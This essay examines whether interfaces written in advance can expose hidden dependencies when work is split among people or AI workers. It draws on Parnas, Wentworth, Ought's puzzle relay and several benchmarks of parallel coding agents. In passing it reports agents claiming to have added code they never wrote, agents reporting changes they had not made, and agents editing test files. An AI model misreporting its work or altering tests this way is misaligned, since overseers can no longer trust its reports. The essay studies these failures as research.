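Few answers to subquestions come with tests that anyone can run. A payroll team can test its module on thousands of invented employees before the first payday, but the city can't test 230 electric buses through next winter before buying them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which the splitter delegates a subtask only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it. This works for mathematical lemmas and for some parts of the bus question, such as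 the length of each route. But the price of electricity in ten years remains a forecast however finely the splitter divides the question, and each further division adds interfaces. Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the worker is a language model, because its behaviour can vary between runs.

The contracts are in ordinary language, which workers can interpret differently. "Replace 200 buses" may mean buying 200 vehicles or providing the service that the current 200 provide, and the first hidden dependency came from that ambiguity. The charging conflict would be hard to spot if one worker wrote "midday top-ups" and the other "off-peak tariff", because the phrases share no words. Gwen Davis, who writes about software development at GitHub, describes a similar problem with the instruction "Analyze this issue and help the team take action." One agent may close the issue, another may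 assign it to somebody and a third may do nothing, and all of these are reasonable readings. Davis recommends making the agent choose from a short list of permitted actions, such as assigning the issue or requesting more information. That works because the software can do only a few things with an issue, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that "the cost of electric buses" might include.

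Answers can also reveal that the splitter should have asked different questions. Programmers revise their requirements too, but usually not because of a number a function returned. In *Recursive amplification*, Ought notes that asking all the subquestions at once is fast but prevents early answers from influencing later questions. In a later chapter, *Amplification Revisited*, the splitter therefore asks them one after another. The splitter can then use the previous answers to write each contract, but has to wait for them and may still need to revise earlier contracts.

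Suppose the city learns about the 3-megawatt limit first. In eight hours, the connection can supply 24,000 kilowatt-hours, or two fifths of what the full fleet needs each day. The council might then ask which 80 diesel buses to replace first, starting with the shortest routes, where an electric bus may need no daytime charging and the city may need no extra vehicles. The old answer of 230 no longer applies. The price of $800,000 a bus no longer applies either, because an order of 80 is outside the range of 150 to 250 in the pricing contract.

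## Can interfaces written in advance expose hidden dependencies?

Filling in contracts for the electric buses exposed two dependencies and missed a third, the depot's connection to the grid. The argument for writing interfaces in advance rests on four premises:

1. The dependencies that matter are assumptions that one answer makes about another.
2. The workers or the splitter can state those assumptions before the work begins.
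3. The statements are precise enough for a mismatch to show.
4. Somebody compares the statements and can act on a mismatch.

If all four are true of a dependency, a written interface will expose it before anyone combines the answers. That could hold for some dependencies, for most or for all. One example is enough to establish "some", and the payroll program supplies it, since a line requiring decimal hours would have shown that 7.30 was wrong. One counterexample is enough to refute "all", and the grid connection is one. "Most" is the claim worth arguing about. It is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a dependency stays hidden if any one premise fails. Suppose the first premise is true of a share *p*₁ of the dependencies, the second of a share *p*₂ of those that remain, and so on. Contracts then expose a share

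*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

of the total. If each share is 80%, contracts expose only 41%. To expose more than half, the four shares would have to be about 84% each.

### Dependencies that run through a third thing

Two answers can interfere with each other even if neither assumes anything about the other. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, quotes a story by the design writer Don Norman about his old refrigerator. Its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", so a buyer would expect each to set the temperature of one compartment. But it had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control affected both temperatures.

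In a simplified model, a refrigerator produces *c* units of cold air and sends a share *s* to the freezer. The freezer gets *sc* and the fresh food gets (1 − *s*)*c*, so with *c* = 100 and *s* = 0.6, they get 60 and 40. Suppose a different worker looks after each compartment and the freezer now needs 70. The freezer's worker raises *s* to 0.7, which leaves only 30 for the fresh food. The other worker restores the fresh food to 40 by raising *c* to 133, but the freezer then gets 93. The right setting is *c* = 110 and *s* = 0.64, but neither worker can find it alone. Both depend on the cooling mechanism, and neither is responsible for it.

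The splitter can repair this by making one worker responsible for the shared thing. A third worker could ask how much cold air each compartment needs, add 70 and 40, and set both controls. The dependency is then between the workers' answers, so a contract can state it. In the bus plan, the splitter would have added a subquestion about the depot's power supply.

Even with an interface written in advance, somebody has to notice what the teams share. *The Plan* recounts a conversation about narrow interfaces, *How to partition teams to move fast?*, which includes an invented company where one team makes a big pile of rocks and another tests widgets. The teams have agreed on the few points where their work meets. The widget team then considers a giant resonator that would shake the entire office building, and the agreement doesn't rule it out.

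A splitter could ask every worker to list whatever they use or disturb outside their own part, such as money, space or electricity, and then look for items on more than one list. This would probably catch the refrigerator, but it would catch the resonator only if the widget team thought of vibration as something that leaves the room. So the first premise can cover shared things too, but only if workers can think of more in advance.

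### What designers learn only by designing

Parnas himself gave some of the best reasons to doubt that interfaces written in advance can expose hidden dependencies. In *A Rational Design Process*, he and Clements argue that nobody has ever derived a software system step by step from a statement of requirements, and that probably nobody ever will. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Programmers discover many of the details only as they write the program, and some of those details invalidate the design. Even if designers had all the facts, they couldn't keep them all in mind. Dividing the program is supposed to solve that problem, but designers have to choose the division while the details still overwhelm them.

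Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommend writing the specifications first, which they call "faking" it. Designers try to write the documents in the ideal order. If they lack some information, they note the gap where the information belongs and proceed as if it were likely to change, which by Parnas's own criterion means confining it to one module. When they find an error, they correct the document and every later document that depends on it. They also record the alternatives they rejected and why. The final documents describe the system as if its designers had known everything from the start, much as a published proof omits the mathematician's failed attempts. Parnas and Clements think the effort is worthwhile even though it can't fully succeed, because people who look for the facts before coding design better and backtrack less.

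A splitter can copy much of this. An entry marked "unknown, likely to change" is safer than a guess, because workers can see not to rely on it. Parnas and Clements also describe an interface specification as the result of negotiation among a module's builders, its users, and reviewers. Negotiation is a good way to find missing assumptions, since users are likely to ask for what the builders forgot. Workers in factored reasoning could do something similar without seeing each other's work, if the splitter sent each draft contract to the workers on both sides before anyone started.

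Parnas and Clements cite a requirements document for software on the A-7E aircraft as evidence that the process is worthwhile. Years later, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and programmers used it to work out what they could change. This shows that a careful document can stay useful for a long time, but not how many dependencies it exposed before coding began.

Another reply is to explore first and write the interfaces afterwards. Berry and Wing (1984) compared writing a formal specification before the program with building a rough prototype first. Both methods can produce good software, and Berry and Wing suggest that this may be mainly because the final program is the second time somebody has thought carefully about the problem. Mathiassen and Seewaldt report that methods mixing specification with prototyping led to products at least comparable in quality to those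 of either method alone.

A splitter could explore first by having AI workers answer every subquestion quickly, collecting the assumptions they needed, and throwing the answers away. The splitter would then write the contracts and send the questions out again. The doubter in *How to partition teams to move fast?* gives compatible advice for unfamiliar problems, which is to proceed on a best guess about which parts are independent but avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse if the guess is wrong.

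This makes the second premise defensible, but only by weakening "in advance" to mean before the final answers instead of before any work. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people who write contracts think about the problem twice, and the second look may help them more than the contracts do.

### Wentworth's doubts and the replies

Wentworth has a more basic doubt, which he summarises in *The Plan* as "You Don't Get To Choose The Problem Factorization". In his view, the problem determines where it can be divided, and people have to study it to find out. If a splitter picks a division without studying the problem, the parts will depend on each other in too many ways for any short interface to cover, however well it is written.

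Wentworth finds support for this in ordinary companies. A product designer who can also program, he says, makes a much better product than a designer and a programmer working together, and a business owner who is an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve such problems, yet no general method exists. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, citing production lines and competitive markets. But a plan to make AI safe by splitting questions requires people to split every subproblem that arises, and a single one they can't split may be enough to make the plan fail.

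An engineer who had worked on many ten-person design teams reported something similar. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm. The engineer expected a project to collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time.

Defenders of factored reasoning point out that large companies accomplish things individuals can't, and that much of the benefit comes from dividing the work. Wentworth replies that the relevant question is whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large part of the task. Defenders also point out that AI workers could be copies of one model with one aim, which should reduce office politics. Wentworth thinks most people in bureaucracies already mean well, and that their good intentions don't prevent bureaucratic problems.

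The most promising answer is that the same budget allows a far more elaborate procedure when one model fills every role. Somebody has to prepare the procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this point but thought that proposals should then make it central and that researchers should test such procedures on people. Contracts are this kind of procedure, but they don't help much with the laser, because a worker who keeps to a contract about lasers has no reason to reconsider the algorithm.

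### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested a severe version of split work from September to November 2018. It asked volunteers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first volunteer had ten minutes to work on a puzzle, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next volunteer continued from those notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the right answer.

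The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. Many of the unsolved puzzles had therefore received about as much time as a single programmer would have taken. Others had received very little, and only 25 of the 40 had more than five players.

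The longest relay involved 41 players and took nearly seven hours. They were counting numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded the digits it had seen, but one faulty line marked the first digit as missing. The program would therefore reject 9876543210, whose only 9 comes first. No player found the faulty line in their ten minutes, and it probably contributed to the relay's failure.

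One player recalled making the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step. In a puzzle about primes, for example, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. On other puzzles, the player opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes needed the whole turn to read them. A participant told Wentworth that when a relay succeeded, it was usually because one person ignored the notes and solved the entire puzzle.

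Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with people working alone. The players had little practice, and few of them worked on each puzzle. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results. At least one defender of factored reasoning had predicted poor results before anyone played, but would have expected considerably better ones from 30-minute turns.

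The relay was also a poor test of contracts, since nobody divided the puzzles or wrote interfaces beforehand. It gives some evidence that people don't readily produce good interfaces while solving a problem against the clock. The test for primes worked because it happened to have an excellent interface, which takes a whole number and returns "yes" or "no". The faulty line was a local error, not a hidden dependency. Checking that piece of code with one well-chosen number would have exposed the error, but nobody had written down what the code was supposed to do.

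### The same words with different meanings

The third premise can fail even when both sides have stated their assumptions honestly and in the same words. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth describes overhearing a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer answered that this would push everything else down. They argued for about 30 minutes before discovering that the designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down.

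Suppose the page has three blocks, each 100 pixels high. Measured from the bottom, they start at 0, 100 and 200, and adding a block at 300 leaves those positions unchanged. Measured from the top, the new block starts at 0 and the others move to 100, 200 and 300. Two contracts could both specify "new block at the top, other blocks unchanged" even if one assumed measurement from the bottom and the other from the top. A splitter comparing the contracts would have found no difference, whereas the designer and the engineer at least knew that they didn't understand each other.

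Adding an example to each clause would help. If both contracts had listed the position of every block before and after the change, the numbers would have differed. But examples reveal only the misunderstandings they happen to cover, and some subjects need many more examples than others. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* contrasts buying petrol with hiring an expert. A petrol buyer only has to specify the type, amount, time and place, because existing standards settle the rest. Someone hiring an expert often can't tell good work from sloppy work, let alone specify it.

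### A question with no short interface

Some precise statements have to be long. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any company that bid for a city contract also gave money to the mayor's campaign. One worker has the list of bidders and another has the list of donors, both drawn from a register of *n* companies. Neither list is suspicious by itself. How much must the workers tell each other to find out whether the lists overlap?

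Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness. The workers can always solve it with *n* + 1 bits, each a yes or no. The first worker sends one bit for each company, and the second replies with the answer. No method that is always right can use fewer bits in the worst case.

The register can be very small and still show why. Take three companies, A, B and C, and consider the cases where the donors are exactly the companies that did not bid. There are eight of these, one for each possible list of bidders, and the right answer is always "no overlap". Now suppose that two of the cases led the workers to exchange exactly the same messages:

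| Case | Bidders | Donors | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B, C | No overlap |
| Second | A, B | C | No overlap |
| Mixed | A, B | B, C | Overlap |

In the mixed case, the worker with the bidders has the same list as in the second case, and the worker with the donors has the same list as in the first. Neither would notice a difference, so they would exchange the same messages again and answer "no overlap", although B is on both lists. The same argument applies to any two of the eight cases, so all eight need different messages. At least one more set of messages has to lead to the answer "overlap". That makes at least nine sets, too many for three bits. With *n* companies there are at least 2ⁿ + 1 sets, so the workers need *n* + 1 bits.

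*The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007) collects broader results. Even if the workers may choose their messages at random and sometimes give a wrong answer, they still need a number of bits proportional to *n*. If each list contains only *k* companies, they need at least a number of bits proportional to *k*, as long as *k* is below some fixed fraction of *n* smaller than one half.

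These results on message length apply to only one way of dividing the information. If the splitter sorts the records by company instead, one worker can check company A for both a bid and a donation, another can check company B, and each returns a single bit. The interface is then very narrow, a small example of Wentworth's point that good divisions depend on the problem. But somebody has to sort the records first, and bringing the two lists together takes about as much communication as before. This may be trivial for a computer, since a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, but it matters more for a worker who is supposed to see only a page or two.

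The limit also applies to contracts themselves. Suppose *n* facts might matter to a project. One worker's answer relies on some of them, and another worker's plan would make some of them false. The two conflict if any fact is in both sets, so checking contracts for conflicts is a case of set disjointness. No short summary of the two sets is guaranteed to reveal every conflict, and whoever compares the contracts may have to read nearly everything in them.

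Checking that two workers used the *same* document takes much less communication. Each can treat the text as one enormous number, divide it by the same randomly chosen prime, and send only the remainder. If the prime is drawn from a large enough range, different documents will rarely leave the same remainder. A splitter can therefore save a lot of reading by giving everyone the same dated timetable or price list and asking each worker to confirm which version they used instead of describing it.

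### Who compares the contracts?

The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter had a correct specification, but nobody used it to check the file. Even when people compare interfaces, unexpected events can still disrupt their work. Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, studied a software project spread over several sites and found that integration was the hardest part. Distance made coordination much worse, largely because informal communication broke down. Their *Architectures, coordination, and distance*, from the same year, concludes that modular design is necessary but not sufficient, because common but unanticipated events can overwhelm a project's communication. In factored reasoning, contracts must replace informal communication from the start.

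Some large projects employ people to compare the work of different teams. The dialogue *How to partition teams to move fast?* describes how Boeing designed its 777 airliner in the 1990s with as many as 240 teams. Each team had an integration manager, who tracked how its changes would affect the other teams and called a joint meeting if the changes were too incompatible. With 240 teams, there are 28,680 pairs to consider. According to a book on industrial megaprojects that the dialogue quotes, breaking a project into at least two subprojects adds about 10 to 12 people to its core team, while building two identical units instead of one adds nobody.

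Parnas and Clements describe a table that could reduce this work. Once designers know all the programs that modules offer each other, they record for every pair whether one program can be correct only when the other is present and correct. A splitter with such a table could compare only the contracts of answers that depend on each other. But a hidden dependency would be missing from the table, so the splitter would wrongly skip that comparison.

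Acting on a mismatch can be harder than finding it. In the dialogue's invented company, a worker on the widget team suspects that the two teams' work is more closely connected than anyone has stated. The manager asks for a specific example and, when the worker has none, concludes that the team should go as fast as possible. The written boundary does some harm here by giving the manager a reason to dismiss a correct suspicion. A splitter can avoid this by letting workers return a doubt in place of an answer and sending another worker to look into it, which takes little extra effort with AI workers. If the doubt is right, the splitter may have to change the division and must be willing to discard finished answers.

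### Predictions for an experiment

If the four premises are true of most dependencies, two things should happen when researchers give several workers parts of one task. The workers should succeed more often as their interfaces become more detailed, at least until the details start to rule out good solutions, as in Parnas's circular shifter. Complete interfaces should also close the coordination gap, which is

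*g* = *s*₁ − *s*ₘ,

where *s*₁ is the success rate of one worker with the whole task and *s*ₘ is that of *m* workers with parts of it.

Interfaces are complete if they leave no hidden coupling, so that any parts that satisfy them will work together. Workers can still make mistakes. If four workers each satisfy their interface 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four succeed 81% of the time. One worker who does all four parts with the same reliability also succeeds 81% of the time, so there is no gap between split and unsplit work. If a gap remains with complete interfaces, splitting must cause some other problem. Workers may violate their interfaces more often when they can't see what the interfaces are for, or the single worker may catch errors by seeing all the parts together.

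The first prediction can be right while the second is wrong. Suppose that detailed interfaces raise the success of several workers from 40% to 55%, but giving the same text to a single worker raises its success from 60% to 75%. The gap is still 20 percentage points, because the interfaces made the task clearer to everyone without helping the workers coordinate. Researchers therefore need to give the single worker the same text. To allow for Berry and Wing's suggestion, they also need a group that gets a second attempt without any contracts.

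To test the second premise, the splitter also has to write the interfaces without seeing a solution. A researcher who already has a correct solution can find every dependency in it, and the resulting contracts could close the gap even if nobody could have written them beforehand. That result would support the other three premises but would not test the second.

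## What goes wrong when coding agents work in parallel

Programming is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers can easily measure the coordination gap. They can give a task to one coding agent or divide it between several, combine the results automatically, and run tests on the combined program. A coding agent is an AI model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It usually starts from a copy of the repository, which holds a program's files and their history, and its finished edits form a patch. A version-control system such as Git then merges the patches without repairing the kind of mismatch that a person combining written answers might quietly fix.

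Git compares text line by line, so it reports a merge conflict when two patches change the same lines in different ways. It merges changes to different lines cleanly even if the program no longer works, as happened with the price cache and the bulk update. Only tests can reveal these faults.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and saw only their own assignments, but could message each other at any time. When Git reported a trivial conflict between their changes, such as one over indentation, a small model tried to resolve it. Eight of the researchers created the 652 tasks by writing features, tests and solutions for 12 open-source libraries. They checked that the features were compatible by writing a version of each program that contained all of them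 and passed every test. In 77% of the tasks, however, their separate solutions to the two features conflicted.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often, a coordination gap of roughly 25 percentage points. The other models tested were MiniMax M2 and two versions of Qwen. Newer models have replaced all five, so the 25% is out of date as a measure of what coding agents can do.

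In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some fall is expected, because more agents means more work that can go wrong. But if each agent had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper fall suggests that the agents also interfered with each other.

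Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a cause. They attributed 21 to failures of *expectation*, in which one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. One agent said it would call its partner's function, then wrote code that ignored it. Another 16 were failures of *commitment*, in which an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to that agent's copy of the code. The remaining 13 were failures of *communication*, such as an agent asking "Which approach would you prefer?" and getting no answer.

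The sample is only 50 attempts, so the order of the causes could easily change in a larger one. But most of these failures happened after one agent had said what it would do. A written interface would have helped only if the agents had followed it.

### Requirements that fit together and requirements that collide

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a different situation, where two developers who may not know about each other each ask an agent to change the same program. Nobody has divided a larger task, so nobody has thought about how the changes fit together. The benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of requirements. One requirement in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing collection of programming tasks. The researchers or GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the other, and people checked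 every pair.

In a *complementary* pair, the two changes have to share an interface. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that calls it and expects a dictionary (a table of keys and values). Git merges the patches cleanly, but the program fails.

In a *contradictory* pair, both changes affect the same piece of code, and the obvious ways of making them are incompatible. Suppose a program sorts names with the Python command `sorted(names)`. One developer wants the sorting to ignore capital letters, and the other wants an option for descending order. The agents might write

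`sorted(names, key=str.lower)`

and

`sorted(names, reverse=descending)`.

Each line is correct, but keeping either one loses the other change. The requirements themselves don't contradict each other, since

`sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`

satisfies both.

Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 35 complementary and 50 contradictory pairs. They merged the patches in three ways and counted a pair as a success if any of the three results passed. Costs in the table are in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), weighted approximately by price. A cost of 1.17 is 17% higher than the cost of one agent handling both requirements.

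| Arrangement | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two agents, aware but without messages | 60% | 1.21 | 26% | 1.14 |
| Messages through a shared file | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
| Required checkpoints through a shared file | 71% | 1.43 | 22% | 1.63 |
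| Required checkpoints through inboxes | 77% | 1.39 | 32% | 2.23 |
| Messages, and each agent sees both requirements | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two turns each | 80% | 1.49 | 50% | 1.88 |

The gap between one agent and two unaware agents is 29 percentage points for complementary pairs and 46 for contradictory ones. Three open-weight models, each run in two coding tools, showed similar drops on all 155 pairs. Their average success fell from 72% to 53% on complementary pairs and from 60% to 19% on contradictory ones.

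The contradictory pairs were bound to be hard, because the researchers kept a pair only if its two reference solutions failed when merged. Two agents that each wrote the expected code would therefore usually fail too. The single agent could also read both requirements, which the others could not. When both agents received both requirements and could exchange messages, the gap shrank to 3 and 6 points, so most of the original gap seems to come from what the agents didn't know about each other's tasks. But in 15% of these conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the work was no longer divided.

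In another comparison, Mediratta and colleagues let agents run the tests that would later decide their success. A single agent with all the tests solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, while two unaware agents, each with the tests for its own requirement, solved only 38%. Having their own tests made the agents better at their own parts, but they couldn't use those tests to check what would happen when Git merged the parts.

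The two kinds of pair also failed differently. In 58% of the contradictory failures among parallel agents, each patch passed its own tests but no combination passed. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of these cases. The most common problem with complementary pairs, found in 53% of their failures, was that the patches merged without a conflict but had mismatched function names, signatures or data shapes.

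These disagreements are less subtle than the invariant behind the price cache. A splitter could specify names, signatures and data shapes before either agent starts. However, 57% of complementary pairs succeeded without communication, perhaps because the existing code led both agents to the same choice.

### Why messages helped so little

Letting agents message each other was not enough in either benchmark. In CooperBench, it did not significantly change the success rate, even though some models used as much as a fifth of their actions for messaging. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of attempts ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

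Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *spatial* coordination, about who edits which lines, from *semantic* coordination, about what the code should do. In one attempt, the agents agreed exactly on who would edit where, and their patches didn't overlap, but they failed because they had never discussed which values to use for certain parameters. Agents that agree only on where each will work can replace a merge conflict with a hidden coupling that Git doesn't report.

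Many of the messages were also poor, with agents repeating themselves, leaving questions unanswered and reporting changes they had not made. The newer agents in ParallACT communicated better. They discussed the relevant code or interface in 88% of the contradictory conversations and 76% of the complementary ones, and reached a specific agreement about names, signatures or who would edit what in 59% and 74%, respectively.

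Agents often failed to use what they had been told. CooperBench inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt, but agents in ParallACT had to check for messages themselves, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Even when agents agreed on a correct design, some runs failed because they had changed variable names or the order of imports, or because each had left the merging to the other.

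Agreements about ownership seemed to help. When both agents knew both requirements, they assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of contradictory conversations, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. That comparison isn't controlled, and agents may find it easier to assign an owner on easier tasks.

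### Taking turns

Running one agent after the other, the simplest arrangement in the table, closes most of the gap at almost no extra cost. The second agent can read the first agent's code, so it doesn't have to guess what a function returns. Giving each agent a second turn cost much more and made no significant difference.

Taking turns creates a different problem, which is that the second agent can overwrite the first agent's work. This happened in 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs. Success on the first requirement was 37% in runs with overwriting and 73% in runs without it. Overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of all handovers when the second agent could see the history of edits. Transcripts suggest this is because an agent that sees who made an edit often compares the edit with its own requirement and replaces it as a failed attempt at that requirement. Without the history, agents sometimes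 treat the same code as part of the program and extend it.

So extra information can do harm if its purpose isn't explained. Similarly, in factored reasoning, a worker who receives the answer "230 buses" from an earlier worker, but not the question it answers, might "correct" it to 200, the number the city runs now.

Taking turns is also slower than working in parallel. With 100 agents, the last would have to wait for 99 others, which Mediratta and colleagues consider impractical for large organisations.

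### Failures that only the combination causes

A failed test on a merged program doesn't prove that the merge caused the failure, because one of the patches may have been wrong all along. Xia and colleagues, whose benchmark is called STALE, therefore run the same tests on each patch alone and on the two together. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and *F* is the set that fails with both, they count

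the tests in *F* that are in neither *F*₁ nor *F*₂.

Suppose patch 1 alone fails test 3, patch 2 alone fails test 7, and the merged program fails tests 3, 7 and 9. Only test 9 counts, because each patch passes it alone. The researchers merge the same patches they tested separately, so chance differences between two attempts by the same agent can't affect the result. However, the result is a count of failed tests, and several failed tests may have a single cause.

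The researchers initially overestimated interference between patches, partly because they tested each patch with only its own task's tests, but tested the merged program with both tasks' tests. If patch 2 broke a test for task 1, the failure appeared only after merging and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran all the tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

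How much interference remained depended heavily on where the tasks came from. Xia and colleagues took pairs of changes that developers of Django, a large web framework, had already reviewed and accepted, and had agents redo both from a common starting point. In 834 runs on 417 pairs, they found one case of interference. They also built 36 tasks around 12 real Django functions. In each, a prepared patch renamed a function, added a required argument or changed the type of the result, while an agent that couldn't see the patch wrote code that used the function. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although the patches merged cleanly.

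Neither rate measures how often parallel agents interfere with each other in everyday work. The 97% comes from tasks that force a clash, because the prepared patch always breaks something the agent has to use. The rate of one in 834 has the opposite problem, because it comes from accepted changes, which developers and reviewers had probably already made compatible. Xia and colleagues also excluded pairs that Git couldn't merge, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one representative batch. A fair estimate would need records of parallel agents at work before anybody reviewed or repaired their patches.

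ParallACT also doesn't estimate how often pairs need coordination, because Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that do. Their results measure how well agents handle such pairs.

The constructed tasks show that the agents lacked information about the other patch. A short message correctly describing it prevented the failure in 89 of the 108 runs. However, the researchers generated these messages from the finished patch, which an agent still at work usually doesn't have.

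### When one agent divides the work

Unlike factored reasoning, these pairs of agents had no splitter who sees the whole question. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial tools that have one: Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. The tools ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, respectively. In each tool, a main agent can decide during a task to start subagents, give them instructions and combine their output. The researchers ran each tool on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs costing more than $20,000.

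The table gives the number of tasks solved with subagents, followed by the number solved without them.

| Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one issue in an existing program (100) | 71 / 71 | 59 / 83 | 59 / 77 |
| Rewrite code in another language (150) | 61 / 60 | 40 / 64 | 58 / 56 |
| Build a program from a description (26) | 15 / 9 | 17 / 15 | 12 / 15 |
| Long series of dependent changes (28) | 7 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 7 |
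| Rebuild a command-line program (50) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| All (354) | 154 / 146 | 122 / 164 | 136 / 155 |

Subagents lowered results most on small tasks, where there was little to divide. They helped most on the long series of changes, though the gains there were only a handful of tasks. The overall losses for Claude Code and Kimi Code are statistically significant, but the gain for Codex is not.

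The three tools used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with subagents as without. The average run with subagents also took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a similar problem among teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate agents, which then used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

A sensible division of work can still fail if the main agent runs out of time to combine the results. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the common code, then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, giving each one specific files and a shared interface. It waited for all of them to finish, wrongly assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline. Several others had already written usable code,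 but the main agent never checked or completed the program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

Parallel work went better when the pieces were clearly separate. While Kimi Code's main agent wrote the central algorithm of a text-extraction package, eight subagents prepared the surrounding files and checks. The job took 468 seconds instead of 734, and all the tests passed. Li and colleagues also found that it helped to have several agents try the same problem independently, or to have a subagent check the main agent's assumptions. For example, Codex passed 292 of 391 tests when it combined the best parts of two attempts to rebuild a game environment, but none when it worked without subagents. These uses need much less coordination because the subagents don't have to produce parts that fit together.

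### Agents that overwrite each other's work

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with subagents and labelled 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. The largest group, 213 problems, was concurrent writes, where agents changed the same or related files without coordinating. In one run, the main agent had already written and built two files when a Codex subagent replaced them with versions that arranged the modules differently. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two versions before it could finish.

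Another 54 problems came from a shared environment. While rebuilding one program, two Claude Code subagents both chose `/tmp/t1` as a temporary folder for test files. One deleted the folder and created its own version, and the other went on testing with the wrong files. Each had used the folder in an ordinary way. Like the two controls on Norman's refrigerator, the subagents depended on each other only through something that neither was responsible for.

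Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, met the same difficulty in a much larger project. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. To avoid duplicated effort, an agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

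This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by changing the tests. GCC, an established compiler, compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

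Even after that, Carlini had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, so testing each file alone would have missed some faults. New features and fixes also often broke parts of the compiler that had worked before, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes. The project shows that parallel agents can build something large, but it doesn't measure the coordination gap because there was no single agent to compare them with.

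Anthropic reports elsewhere that simple groups of agents already work for problems that divide into many independent parts, such as searching for security flaws, where each agent can examine a different file or program. The kernel became manageable when Carlini made it more like one of these problems.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reached the stricter conclusion that every subagent should get the main agent's full context and history, which is nearly the opposite of factored reasoning. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition's Walden Yan points out that "lots of actions can basically carry these implicit decisions", such as a choice of style or of which existing functions to call. Agents working in parallel don't see each other's decisions, so their work may not fit together.

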